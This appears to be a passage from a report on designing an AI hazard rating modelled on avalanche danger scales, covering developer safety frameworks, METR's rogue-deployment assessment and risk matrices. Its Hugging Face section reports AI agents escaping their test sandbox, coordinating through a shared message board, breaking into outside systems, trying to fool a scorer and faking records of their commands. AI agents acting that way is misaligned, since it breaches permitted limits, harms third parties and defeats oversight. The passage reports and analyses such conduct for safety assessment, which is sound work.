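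Permissions and settings matter as well as user numbers. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) argues that risks now arise from tools, business processes and social networks as well as from a single model's answers. The Shanghai researchers tested whether groups of AI agents would collude to commit fraud, but they didn't assign the results a zone because, they explained, model capability alone isn't enough to assess that risk.

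Liu and colleagues do cite some figures on use. Data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, show that open models handled about a third of its traffic by late 2025. They give this as a reason to test open models but don't include it in any score. The data would be only a rough guide to how models are used, because they count the text passing through one service and don't show whether a model was writing a poem or had access to a company's payment system.

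## What can outsiders learn about deployment and safeguards?

Benchmark dashboards cover capabilities fairly well, but a hazard rating also has to reflect how widely people use AI and how strong its safeguards are. The leading American developers publish a lot about their safeguards, and outside reviewers have begun to check some of it. Public information about deployment is much poorer. Companies announce user numbers selectively and say little about what those users allow AI to do.

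### How developers tie safeguards to capabilities

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a framework that describes dangerous capabilities and requires the company to apply stronger safeguards to any model that has them.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic promises to screen prompts and responses, pay outsiders to find ways around the screening, and guard the weights against theft. A model reaches the higher threshold if it could replace one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Other thresholds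 cover models that could sabotage the organisations that rely on them, and models that could automate AI research.

For each threshold, the policy lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what its rivals do and those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. For the higher weapons threshold, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses, but it recommends that the industry be able to stop even well-resourced attackers. Comparing the two lists shows how the company's plans differ from its recommendations, but it can't measure the actual safeguard gap because it doesn't show what protection is in place.

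OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability levels. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with "Critical" capability could open up unprecedented ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a High model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

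Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels for some dangers, including weapons that could cause significant but not severe harm. Google also recommends how securely a company should protect a model's weights at each critical level, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. It recommends security level 2+ for models that could greatly help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, level 3 for those that substantially speed up AI research, and level 4 for those that can fully automate a research team's work.

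### Why one company's level doesn't fit another's model

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Google's "critical" level for cyberattacks does not require this. A model reaches it if it helps attackers enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm, which it might do by assisting a skilled hacker. Google's "critical" therefore sounds closer to OpenAI's "High".

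The thresholds for speeding up AI research also differ. One way to reach Anthropic's is for AI progress to run at double its normal rate, with automation plausibly a major cause. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, computing power triples and training methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so an 81-fold gain in one year would be double the normal rate. Google's threshold is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and Google gives no number. A 27-fold gain in one year would be one and a half times the normal rate, since 9^1.5 = 27. That falls short of Anthropic's threshold but might well reach Google's.

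Two companies could rate the same model differently even if their thresholds were worded identically, because each tests its own models and judges the results. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its research threshold, but said that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. Google also acknowledges using some subjective analysis. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on Google's April update, welcomes the new levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

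The definitions also change. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. It revised one definition in April because readers could have taken "doubling the rate of progress" to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which doesn't necessarily double progress. An AI rating built on company levels would have to record which version each level came from.

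Google's decisions about acceptable risk also depend partly on its rivals. If another company's public model is equally capable and has few safeguards, Google may reason that releasing its own model adds little danger. This reasoning is sensible for a single release, but if five companies use it in turn, each can release a dangerous model and truthfully say that it made little difference. A public rating therefore has to measure the danger from all five.

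### What happened when models came close

Events in August 2026 showed how much outsiders can learn when a company chooses to disclose information, and what a published framework can leave out. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out Critical capability in its upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before.

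The framework gave outsiders little idea of what should happen next. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, noted that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capability. On 18 August OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It had also made a new monitoring system mandatory for training its most capable models. The system checks the models' internal activity as they work, is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, and adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost.

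That is unusually specific information about a safeguard, but outsiders can't tell from a list of safeguards whether they are switched on. OpenAI also admitted that it had not been running monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face during testing, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI has since described its protections at each stage in *Managing frontier AI risk*: isolated environments for research, alignment tests and close monitoring for models that staff use, and defences against misuse for public releases. In late September the company was also working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risk. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

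Anthropic already publishes arguments of this kind. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its case about misaligned AI into numbered claims, one of which is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists ways the case could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A critic can therefore dispute a particular step instead of the overall conclusion.

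METR, the evaluation group, reviewed a different part of that report, with access to a private version and other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders with only the public documents can hardly settle whether a model has crossed a threshold when the company and a well-informed reviewer can disagree about it.

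Two weeks after the review, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, said that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. The public can learn from this that something has changed, but would need the details to work out how much more dangerous conditions had become.

### METR's look inside four companies

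Staff at AI companies use models that the public can't yet buy, and those models may have access to valuable code and computers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed this internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, the reasoning those models write out before answering, and unpublished information about how staff used and monitored AI.

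METR wanted to know whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence as a detective might:

- **Means** are the harmful actions that agents are able to take.
- **Motive** is whether they might attempt them.
- **Opportunity** is whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards.

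Means, motive and opportunity all matter, because an agent might be able to copy itself to another server but never try, or it might try and be caught by a security team within minutes. METR concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had all three for starting small rogue deployments, but that they lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious security and monitoring. This is a judgment about what was possible, and METR did not give a probability.

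Of the three headings, means correspond to capability in the proposed hazard rating, and opportunity depends largely on the safeguard gap. Motive doesn't clearly fit under capability, deployment or safeguards. When a criminal misuses AI, the criminal supplies the motive, but a rating for loss of control would also need evidence about how models tend to behave when nobody has told them to do harm.

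METR's method also resembles a hazard rating in that it was designed to be repeated regularly. METR assessed companies at a particular time instead of waiting for a new model, which is useful because conditions inside a company can change between releases. It expected plausible rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so its finding could soon be out of date. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

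The four companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But a company could leave at any point before approving the use of its unpublished information, and METR would not disclose that it had left, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Companies could also remove or anonymise information about themselves, and METR disclosed such changes only when it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

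METR is open about the reason, which is that its work depends on good relations with the companies. It stands by its conclusions, and the report is still much better evidence about internal AI use than outsiders had before. But a reader who wants to know which of the four was the weakest won't find out. (OpenAI has since taken in four outside assessors, including METR, and a later section considers whether such access could support an official rating.)

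### What a company's grade measures

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute collected public documents, benchmark results and answers to a company survey up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts then graded each company from A to F in each area. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

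Anthropic led in five areas and OpenAI in the sixth, risk assessment. The weakest area was "existential safety", where no company got more than a C− and most got a D or worse. The seven experts' individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means they all agreed or were far apart.

The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a red line. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared 12 companies' policies and found that eight included conditions for halting development. Anthropic's first policy was among the clearest. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

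When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. The index's reviewers called the retreat a "moving goalpost" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would achieve little, but a promise that depends on what competitors do gives the public much less to rely on, because outsiders can't easily tell when its conditions apply.

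The weaker pledges have not been a perfect guide to behaviour either. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Its chief executive still opposes pausing development, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A pause in general release keeps new capabilities away from most users, but it needn't reduce the internal use that METR examined.

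The index grades companies on their conduct, so even the top company may add more to the danger than a careless rival with a weak, little-used model. Some indicators, such as whistleblower protection, are good reasons to trust a company but don't immediately affect how easily someone could misuse its products.

The index itself suggests ways in which companies could improve their scores "with relatively modest effort". For the Chinese developer Z.ai, these include publishing a safety framework and a whistleblower policy. Doing so would be worthwhile, but the company's models would be just as dangerous the next day. (Z.ai has since helped write the framework for open-weight models described in the previous section.)

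Averages can also hide a serious weakness. The index counts an A as 4, a B as 3 and so on down to 0 for an F. Suppose a company got a B in five areas and an F in existential safety, and all six counted equally. Its average would be 15 ÷ 6 = 2.5, halfway between a C and a B, even though it failed in the area that matters most for a catastrophe.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades only companies' written safety frameworks, based on how well they follow good risk management. In its 2025 ratings, no company scored above 35 per cent. Anthropic and Google have since revised their frameworks, so those scores are out of date. They were also a less direct measure of public danger than the Future of Life Institute's grades, because a company can write an excellent framework and then fail to follow it.

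### Counting deployment

No similar index covers deployment breadth. Outsiders can piece together some of it, but each source leaves out something a rating would need.

| What to count | What outsiders can find | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Totals that companies choose to announce | A common definition, and what people use AI for |
| Agents with access to accounts | Occasional figures for particular products | What the agents may do without asking |
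| Open-weight models | Release dates and download counts | How many copies are running, and who has removed the safeguards |
| Use inside AI companies | Companies' risk reports and METR's assessment | Regular figures that readers can compare |

User totals are the easiest deployment figures to find, but companies count users over different periods. If one company reports 300 million monthly users and another reports 200 million weekly users, outsiders can't tell which product is more widely used, because some of the first company's users may open its product only once a month.

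Download counts for open-weight models are even harder to interpret. One company might download a model once and offer it to a million customers, while an automated system might download the same files a thousand times for testing. After a download, the developer usually can't see what happens to the model or take it back.

No developer regularly publishes how many of its agents can spend money, send messages or change important files without a person's approval. Developers also don't publish comparable figures for how many people try to get help with weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI regularly reports on malicious use it has disrupted, which counts in its favour in the Future of Life Institute's index. These reports help outsiders learn about attackers' methods, but they cover only the cases OpenAI caught, so a rise in cases could mean more attempts or better detection.

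AI companies have some good reasons not to publish detailed figures, which could reveal business secrets or show attackers where monitoring is weak. But broad ranges would be enough for many purposes, and a rating service could gather some information without the companies' help by surveying households and businesses several times a year about what they allow AI agents to do. Such a survey would miss people who hide their use, including most criminals, but it would show whether ordinary users were giving agents more control.

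### Why incident counts lag behind

Deployment is hard to observe, but outsiders can try to count the harm it causes. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes one attempt. The tracker takes reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection, and uses an AI model to classify each incident. The model rates the severity of ten types of harm and records the kind of risk, whether the harm was intentional, and when in the system's life it arose. It also assigns a risk tier from the EU's AI Act.

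MIT tested these classifications on ten incidents that two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research also classified. The reviewers often disagreed about how serious the harm was, scoring only 0.31 out of 1 for agreement. They reached 0.56 on the EU tiers, but four of the eight AI models agreed with the reviewers' final answers on those tiers less than chance would predict. After MIT clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human level of agreement on all five sets of categories.

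This is encouraging for sorting incidents by subject, but less so for judging severity, where the human standard was low. MIT improved the instructions using the same ten incidents it then tested them on, so the result probably overstates the model's performance. MIT plans a larger study and will set some incidents aside for checking.

Incident counts would lag behind current danger even if incidents were classified better. Suppose a new model makes a kind of fraud much easier in January. Criminals start using the model in March, victims notice in May, and the first reports reach the database in July. A rating based on capability and safeguards could have risen in January, six months before one based on incidents. The delay would matter most for a catastrophe, because the first incident recorded might be the catastrophe itself.

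The count also depends on who reports. If 200 incidents happen every month and the share that reaches the database rises from 10 to 20 per cent, the count doubles from 20 to 40 even though nothing has become more dangerous. The count can also fall without anything becoming safer, when a type of incident becomes so familiar that journalists stop writing about it. Languages and countries with fewer reporters are likely to be under-represented, and victims may not know that AI was involved.

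An incident database is still useful for learning how things go wrong and for checking a rating afterwards. It would be more useful with better information about near misses, which are like the cracks in the snow that avalanche observers report. Many near misses happen inside companies, and the public learns about them only if the company, a regulator or an employee discloses them.

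## How could capability, deployment and safeguards be combined into one rating?

Capability, deployment breadth and the safeguard gap have no common unit, so they can't simply be added. European avalanche forecasters have the same problem with snow stability, frequency and avalanche size, and they use a look-up table that assigns a danger level to each combination. A similar table could produce an AI rating and would avoid some mistakes that come from averaging or multiplying grades. But experts would have to choose the level in each cell, and so far they have almost no record to check their choices against.

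### An illustrative matrix for cyberattack

The design below is only an illustration. No organisation uses it, and its grades, levels and dates are inventions. Each condition has three grades.

| Grade | Capability | Deployment breadth | Safeguard gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speeds up parts of an attack for someone who already knows how to carry one out | Only the developer's staff and vetted partners can use the model | Small: skilled testers rarely get past the protections in weeks of trying |
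| 2 | Can break into a well-defended organisation with little human guidance | Anyone can buy access, but agents usually need approval for important actions | Moderate: skilled testers get past the protections within days |
| 3 | Can disrupt essential services in many places at once, faster than defenders can restore them | Anyone can run a copy, or millions of agents act in people's accounts without asking | Large: ordinary users get past the protections within hours, or the protections are off |

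The issuer sorts models into groups with the same grades and looks up a level for each group, from 1 (low) to 5 (extreme).

| Capability | Deployment | Small gap | Moderate gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

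The published rating is the highest level given to any group, just as an avalanche rating depends on the worst of several problems. The cells reflect two main judgments. A weak model never gets above level 2, however many people use it, because it adds little to what attackers can already do. Level 5 requires the highest grade of capability.

On the first invented date, 1 March, every available model has capability grade 1. People use these models everywhere, and anyone can download versions without protections, so deployment and the safeguard gap are both at grade 3. The combined rating is 2.

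By 1 September, a company has released a model that can break into a well-defended organisation. Anyone can buy access, its agents ask before they do anything important, and skilled testers needed three days to get past its protections. The new model gets grade 2 on all three conditions, which gives level 3. The older models still in use are at level 2, so the new model raises the published rating from 2 to 3.

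Simple arithmetic would have missed the change:

| Method | Older models (1, 3, 3) | New model (2, 2, 2) | Does the rating rise in September? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| Average of the grades | 2.33 | 2 | No |
| Product of the grades | 9 | 8 | No |
| Worst grade | 3 | 2 | No |

The average goes wrong because wide use and poor protection make up for the older models' inability to do much harm.

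The grades are ranks, so multiplying them gives a result that depends on how the issuer numbers them, even though it looks more scientific because engineers multiply hazard, exposure and vulnerability. If the lowest grade were 0 instead of 1, the older models would score 0 × 2 × 2 = 0 and the new one 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. Their order would reverse although nothing about the models had changed.

Using the worst of the three grades as the rating is cautious, but once any condition reaches grade 3, changes in the other two no longer affect the rating.

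The combined rating could also be the mildest grade, because an attacker needs a capable model, access to it and a way past its protections. This rule puts the two groups in the right order. But it gives the lowest rating to any model that a company keeps to itself, even if it is extremely capable and nobody is watching it. The largest AI security incident of July 2026 mainly involved a model of that kind.

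### Cox's critique of risk matrices

Many organisations use tables that combine a risk's frequency with its severity, in fields from highway construction to terrorism analysis. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) pointed out that little research had tested whether these tables improve decisions, and showed mathematically how they can lead to worse ones.

Suppose a table scores probability and loss from 0 to 1 and splits each scale at 0.5. It rates a risk "low" if both numbers are below 0.5 and "medium" if only one is above. A 0.4 chance of losing 0.35 is rated low, with an expected loss of 0.14. A 0.65 chance of losing 0.1 is rated medium, although its expected loss is only 0.065.

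In Cox's example, probability and loss always add up to 0.75, so the more likely events do less damage. Every risk in the "low" cell is then larger than every risk in a "medium" cell, and a manager who trusted the table would do worse than by choosing at random. Cyberattacks probably have a similar pattern, with many minor ones and very few disasters.

Cox also objected that such tables give very different risks the same rating. In the illustrative matrix, a model that can barely break into one well-defended company has the same capability grade as one that can break into hundreds.

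Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the conditions under which a table's ranking can match the underlying numbers. Under these conditions, a cell with the top rating must not touch a cell with the bottom rating, because two almost identical risks on either side of the line would then get opposite ratings. The illustrative matrix meets this condition, but nobody can say whether it ranks AI risks correctly, because that would require knowing the expected losses.

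Some critics would drop the tables altogether. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, a 2021 paper that builds on Cox's work, argues for using measured quantities and probability distributions that show the uncertainty. The risk practitioner Julian Talbot accepts most of the critics' findings but thinks they apply mainly within the scope of their studies. In his view, studying a badly defined table without the information behind it shows little about how tables perform in practice.

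Talbot's reply doesn't remove Cox's reversals, which follow from arithmetic. A better defence of a table for AI is that reliable numbers aren't available yet. A construction firm can find out how often cranes fail, but experts' probabilities for the worst AI harms still differ widely. Multiplying one of them by an estimated loss would produce a precise number with little evidence to support it. Cox, too, advised people to use matrices cautiously and explain the judgments they contain, rather than abandon them. For an AI rating, that means publishing the measurements behind each grade and the reasons for each cell. It also means replacing grades with numbers wherever good numbers become available.

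### One level or one for each harm?

An issuer could publish separate levels for cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and manipulation, or combine them into one headline level. A single level is easier to remember, but averaging the four would hide a serious danger when the other three are mild.

If the headline rating were the highest of the four hazard levels, it could be high in most weeks, and readers couldn't tell when one danger had replaced another. For example, if each hazard were at level 4 or above in a quarter of all weeks, independently of the others, the headline would be at 4 or above in 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68 per cent, of weeks. Four separate levels are harder to fit into a headline but much more informative. Each hazard also needs its own definitions, since breaking into computers and helping someone grow a pathogen require different tests.

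### Percentiles or fixed thresholds?

Percentiles work for drought because rainfall goes up and down, but the best AI capability hardly ever goes down. If it rose every month for three years, every month would be at the 100th percentile of the months so far, and the rating would stay in the top class whether models were improving slowly or quickly. Percentiles could still be useful for a measurement that fluctuates, such as how often users try to get help with an attack.

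Fixed thresholds are better for capability, but they need a reference point outside the models. The illustrative matrix uses "a well-defended organisation" as that reference point, but defences improve over time. A model that can break into a typical bank's systems today might fail against the same bank two years later. The public wants to know about present danger, so testers should measure models against present defences. They should also keep running some older tests to show whether a change in the grade came from better models or better defences.

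### Leaving room at the top

If conditions reach the highest level in the first year, the scale can't show them getting worse after that. The illustrative matrix therefore reserves level 5 for models that could disrupt essential services in many places at once. This makes the matrix coarse in the way Cox criticised, because capability grade 2 has to cover everything between a single break-in and a national emergency. An arrow beside the level could show whether conditions are improving or worsening within it.

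If the scale needs a higher level, the issuer should add one without changing the existing definitions. When Australia added "catastrophic", it also raised the threshold for "extreme", so "extreme" described different weather before and after the change.

### How could the level ever fall?

Developers can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so in the illustrative matrix an open-weight model stays at grade 3 on both deployment and safeguards as long as people keep copies.

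An open-weight model's capability grade can still fall if testers measure it against current defences. Suppose a model starts at capability grade 2, which puts it at level 4. Over the next two years, software companies fix the kinds of flaws it can find, and testers conclude that it now only speeds up parts of an attack. Its capability grade drops to 1 and its level to 2, although just as many copies exist.

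The rating can also rise again, because people can retrain an old model or connect it to better tools. The biological rating might remain high long after the cyberattack rating has come down, because a company can install a software update in days, while a vaccine against a new pathogen takes months or years.

### Showing how sure the issuer is

The danger and the strength of the evidence for it are separate matters. If the issuer raised the level whenever evidence was thin, readers couldn't tell whether a high level reflected a well-documented danger or a lack of evidence.

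Several assessors could grade the conditions independently, and the issuer could publish how their grades split. If five of nine choose level 3 and four choose level 4, the notice might read "level 3, with level 4 also plausible". The issuer should also list any important missing information. Nine assessors may agree only because they all relied on the same company's incomplete report, which would make their agreement much weaker evidence than it appears.

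### Counting unreleased models

A model can do damage before its developer releases it, so the rating needs to cover unreleased models. The illustrative matrix puts them at deployment grade 1. An unreleased model with capability grade 2 is at level 1 if the developer's protections are strong and level 3 if they are poor or switched off.

The information needed for the rating is hard to get, because public figures for the safeguards on a released product may have little to do with the safeguards on the company's internal tests. Publishing the rating can also reveal confidential information. If only one developer could plausibly have built a more capable model, rivals and attackers would infer from a sudden rise in the rating that it had. The issuer could report a level without naming the company, but this offers limited protection because there are so few leading developers.

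### How AI differs from snow

Unlike snow, frontier AI is a hazard that people are still building. A company that sees the hazard level rise can fix its safeguards or delay a release, so a rating might reduce the danger as well as people's exposure to it.

Developers could also improve the score without improving safety. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Suppose testers send a model 500 harmful requests and 50 succeed. The developer then trains the model on those requests, and only five succeed when the test is repeated. If 45 of 500 new requests would still succeed, the measured success rate has fallen from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, but the real rate has fallen only to 9 per cent. The issuer can reduce this problem by writing new requests for every assessment and keeping them secret.

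Attackers could use a detailed account of weak safeguards to choose a target, so the issuer might have to publish less than an avalanche service does.

Avalanche forecasters can also learn from decades of records, because a weak layer of snow buried in 1990 obeyed the same physics as one buried today. Records of AI incidents become outdated much faster, so those from 2023 involving chatbots that only answered questions are of limited use for judging the danger from thousands of agents that can run programs and exchange messages. Experts would have to revise the matrix as AI changed, and each revision would make past levels harder to compare with present ones.

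### What happened at Hugging Face

METR's assessment of conditions inside four AI companies, published in May 2026, found that AI agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments. Two months later, without anyone telling them to, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This looks like a success for describing conditions instead of predicting incidents, but that depends on the details of the break-in.

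OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff ran the tests with reduced safeguards to see what the models could do. They meant each agent to work alone on an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. But the agents could install software through a shared internal service called Artifactory.

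The agents had instructions to attack software, but not to attack Hugging Face. The trouble had started well before July. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's account, but Sabin (2026) reported the June alert in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in Artifactory |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet through Artifactory |
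| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory; a security tool raises an alert, but staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–8 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage; OpenAI rebuilds Artifactory, and agents soon create a new message board in it |
| 10–12 July | Agents find exposed Hugging Face credentials and take control of parts of its systems |
| 13–19 July | Agents break into OpenAI's own research systems, until an alert leads staff to stop the tests |
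| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role, five days after Hugging Face reported the attack |

Two researchers from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Sabin reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

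An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of this activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of it, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation.

The accounts differ somewhat on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described the agents as trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the flags, but wrongly expected that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Most attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

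Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

### Were METR's conditions the relevant ones?

The incident involved the means, motive and opportunity that METR had looked for. The agents could find and combine unknown security flaws, they were willing to go beyond their task, and OpenAI's safeguards didn't stop them in time. OpenAI's staff didn't know what the agents were doing together, but OpenAI had started the tests itself, so the agents weren't a rogue deployment in the full sense. The activity ended when staff intervened, which fits METR's view that such deployments would not yet be very robust.

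The safeguard gap seems to have been especially important. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the models' written reasoning on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later test, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. These are OpenAI's own findings, made after it knew what to look for, and the independent investigation didn't cover the effectiveness of its safeguards.

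The main model had no public users, so public deployment hardly mattered. A rating based only on released products would have missed the most important conditions.

Hugging Face's response also complicates the safeguard grade. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but safety filters blocked their requests for containing real attack code. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on their own computers (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). Stricter refusals can therefore hinder defenders as well as attackers, unless companies give trusted defenders special access. Open-weight models make a rating hard to lower, but in this case one helped the defenders.

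The incident also showed that an AI rating may have to rely on evidence that the systems under assessment can alter, a problem avalanche observers don't have. The agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that investigators examined, they had made it look as though they had run a different command. The fakes were small experiments and easy to spot.

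### Why one match proves little

METR gave no probability, so its assessment would have been just as defensible if nothing had happened by December. The assessment also did not lead everyone at METR to expect an attack of this size. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that she began the investigation with a fundamentally wrong idea of the incident, having imagined a few agents escaping separately and stealing answers.

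A match between a warning and an event is even weaker evidence when someone picks it out afterwards. Suppose 20 organisations each publish a warning about AI, and each warning has a 10 per cent chance of appearing to fit something that happens in the next six months. If the warnings are independent, the chance that at least one appears to fit is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. Someone who looks back for a successful warning will probably find one even if none of the organisations has special insight.

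The illustrative matrix can also produce a suitable level for OpenAI's tests in July. Capability grade 2, deployment grade 1 and a large safeguard gap give level 3, "considerable". But anyone who designs a table after an incident can choose cells that produce a suitable level.

One incident would give a rating scale only a little support, even if the level had been published in advance. Suppose 80 per cent of serious incidents happen during "high" periods if the scale works, and 50 per cent do if it is useless and rates half of all periods "high". An incident is then 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 times as likely to fall in a "high" period if the scale works. Five independent incidents would be 1.6⁵, or about 10, times as likely to all fall in "high" periods.

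The other incidents of summer 2026 don't add many independent cases. Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had also broken into real systems during testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had deliberately run its models without cyber safeguards, much as OpenAI had, and that a mistake in a partner's test environment had given the models internet access. Companies were also searching their records more thoroughly after the Hugging Face attack, so the apparent cluster may partly result from the extra searching.

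### What a record of near misses could show

Anthropic reported that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Because Anthropic also counted the uneventful runs, others can compare this rate with the rate in a later period or at another company, provided that the tests are similar.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such events systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. A log used to test a rating would need to record the date of each near miss, the model's capability and permissions, which safeguards were running, how far the model got and what stopped it. It would also need the total number of runs, including those at companies that found no near misses.

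Suppose companies logged 200,000 runs with full monitoring and 200,000 similar runs without it, and agents broke out of their permitted environment in four of the first group and 20 of the second. If monitoring made no difference and the events were independent, the chance of at least 20 of the 24 falling in the second group would be less than 1 in 1,000. That would be good evidence that the safeguard gap belongs in the rating. Companies would have to search both sets of records equally hard, though, or monitored runs might seem more dangerous only because more of their breakouts were noticed.

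The record could also test the level, if the issuer published the level before the incidents happened. By the end of June, OpenAI's agents had left messages for each other, reached the internet and gained administrator access. If OpenAI had reported those events to a shared log, an issuer could have raised the level for unreleased models about two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

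## Do people understand and act on ratings better than on probabilities?

An AI rating that rises two weeks before an attack is useful only if people read it correctly and act on it. Researchers have tested how people respond to avalanche levels, tornado warnings and forecasts of icy roads. In laboratory games, people who saw a percentage understood the danger better and made better decisions than people who saw a colour or a warning word, although colours and words made people more cautious. However, the experimenters knew the true probabilities, which nobody knows for AI.

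### How skiers read the danger levels

*A user perspective on the avalanche danger scale* (Morgan, Haegeli and colleagues, 2023) analysed 3,195 online survey responses from people who ski, snowshoe or ride snowmobiles in the North American backcountry. Respondents rated how severe conditions are at each of the five danger levels, on a scale from 0 to 100. About 65 per cent saw the steps between levels as roughly equal, and 28 per cent saw them as shrinking towards the top. Only 7 per cent saw them as growing, although earlier studies found that the danger increases two to four times with each level.

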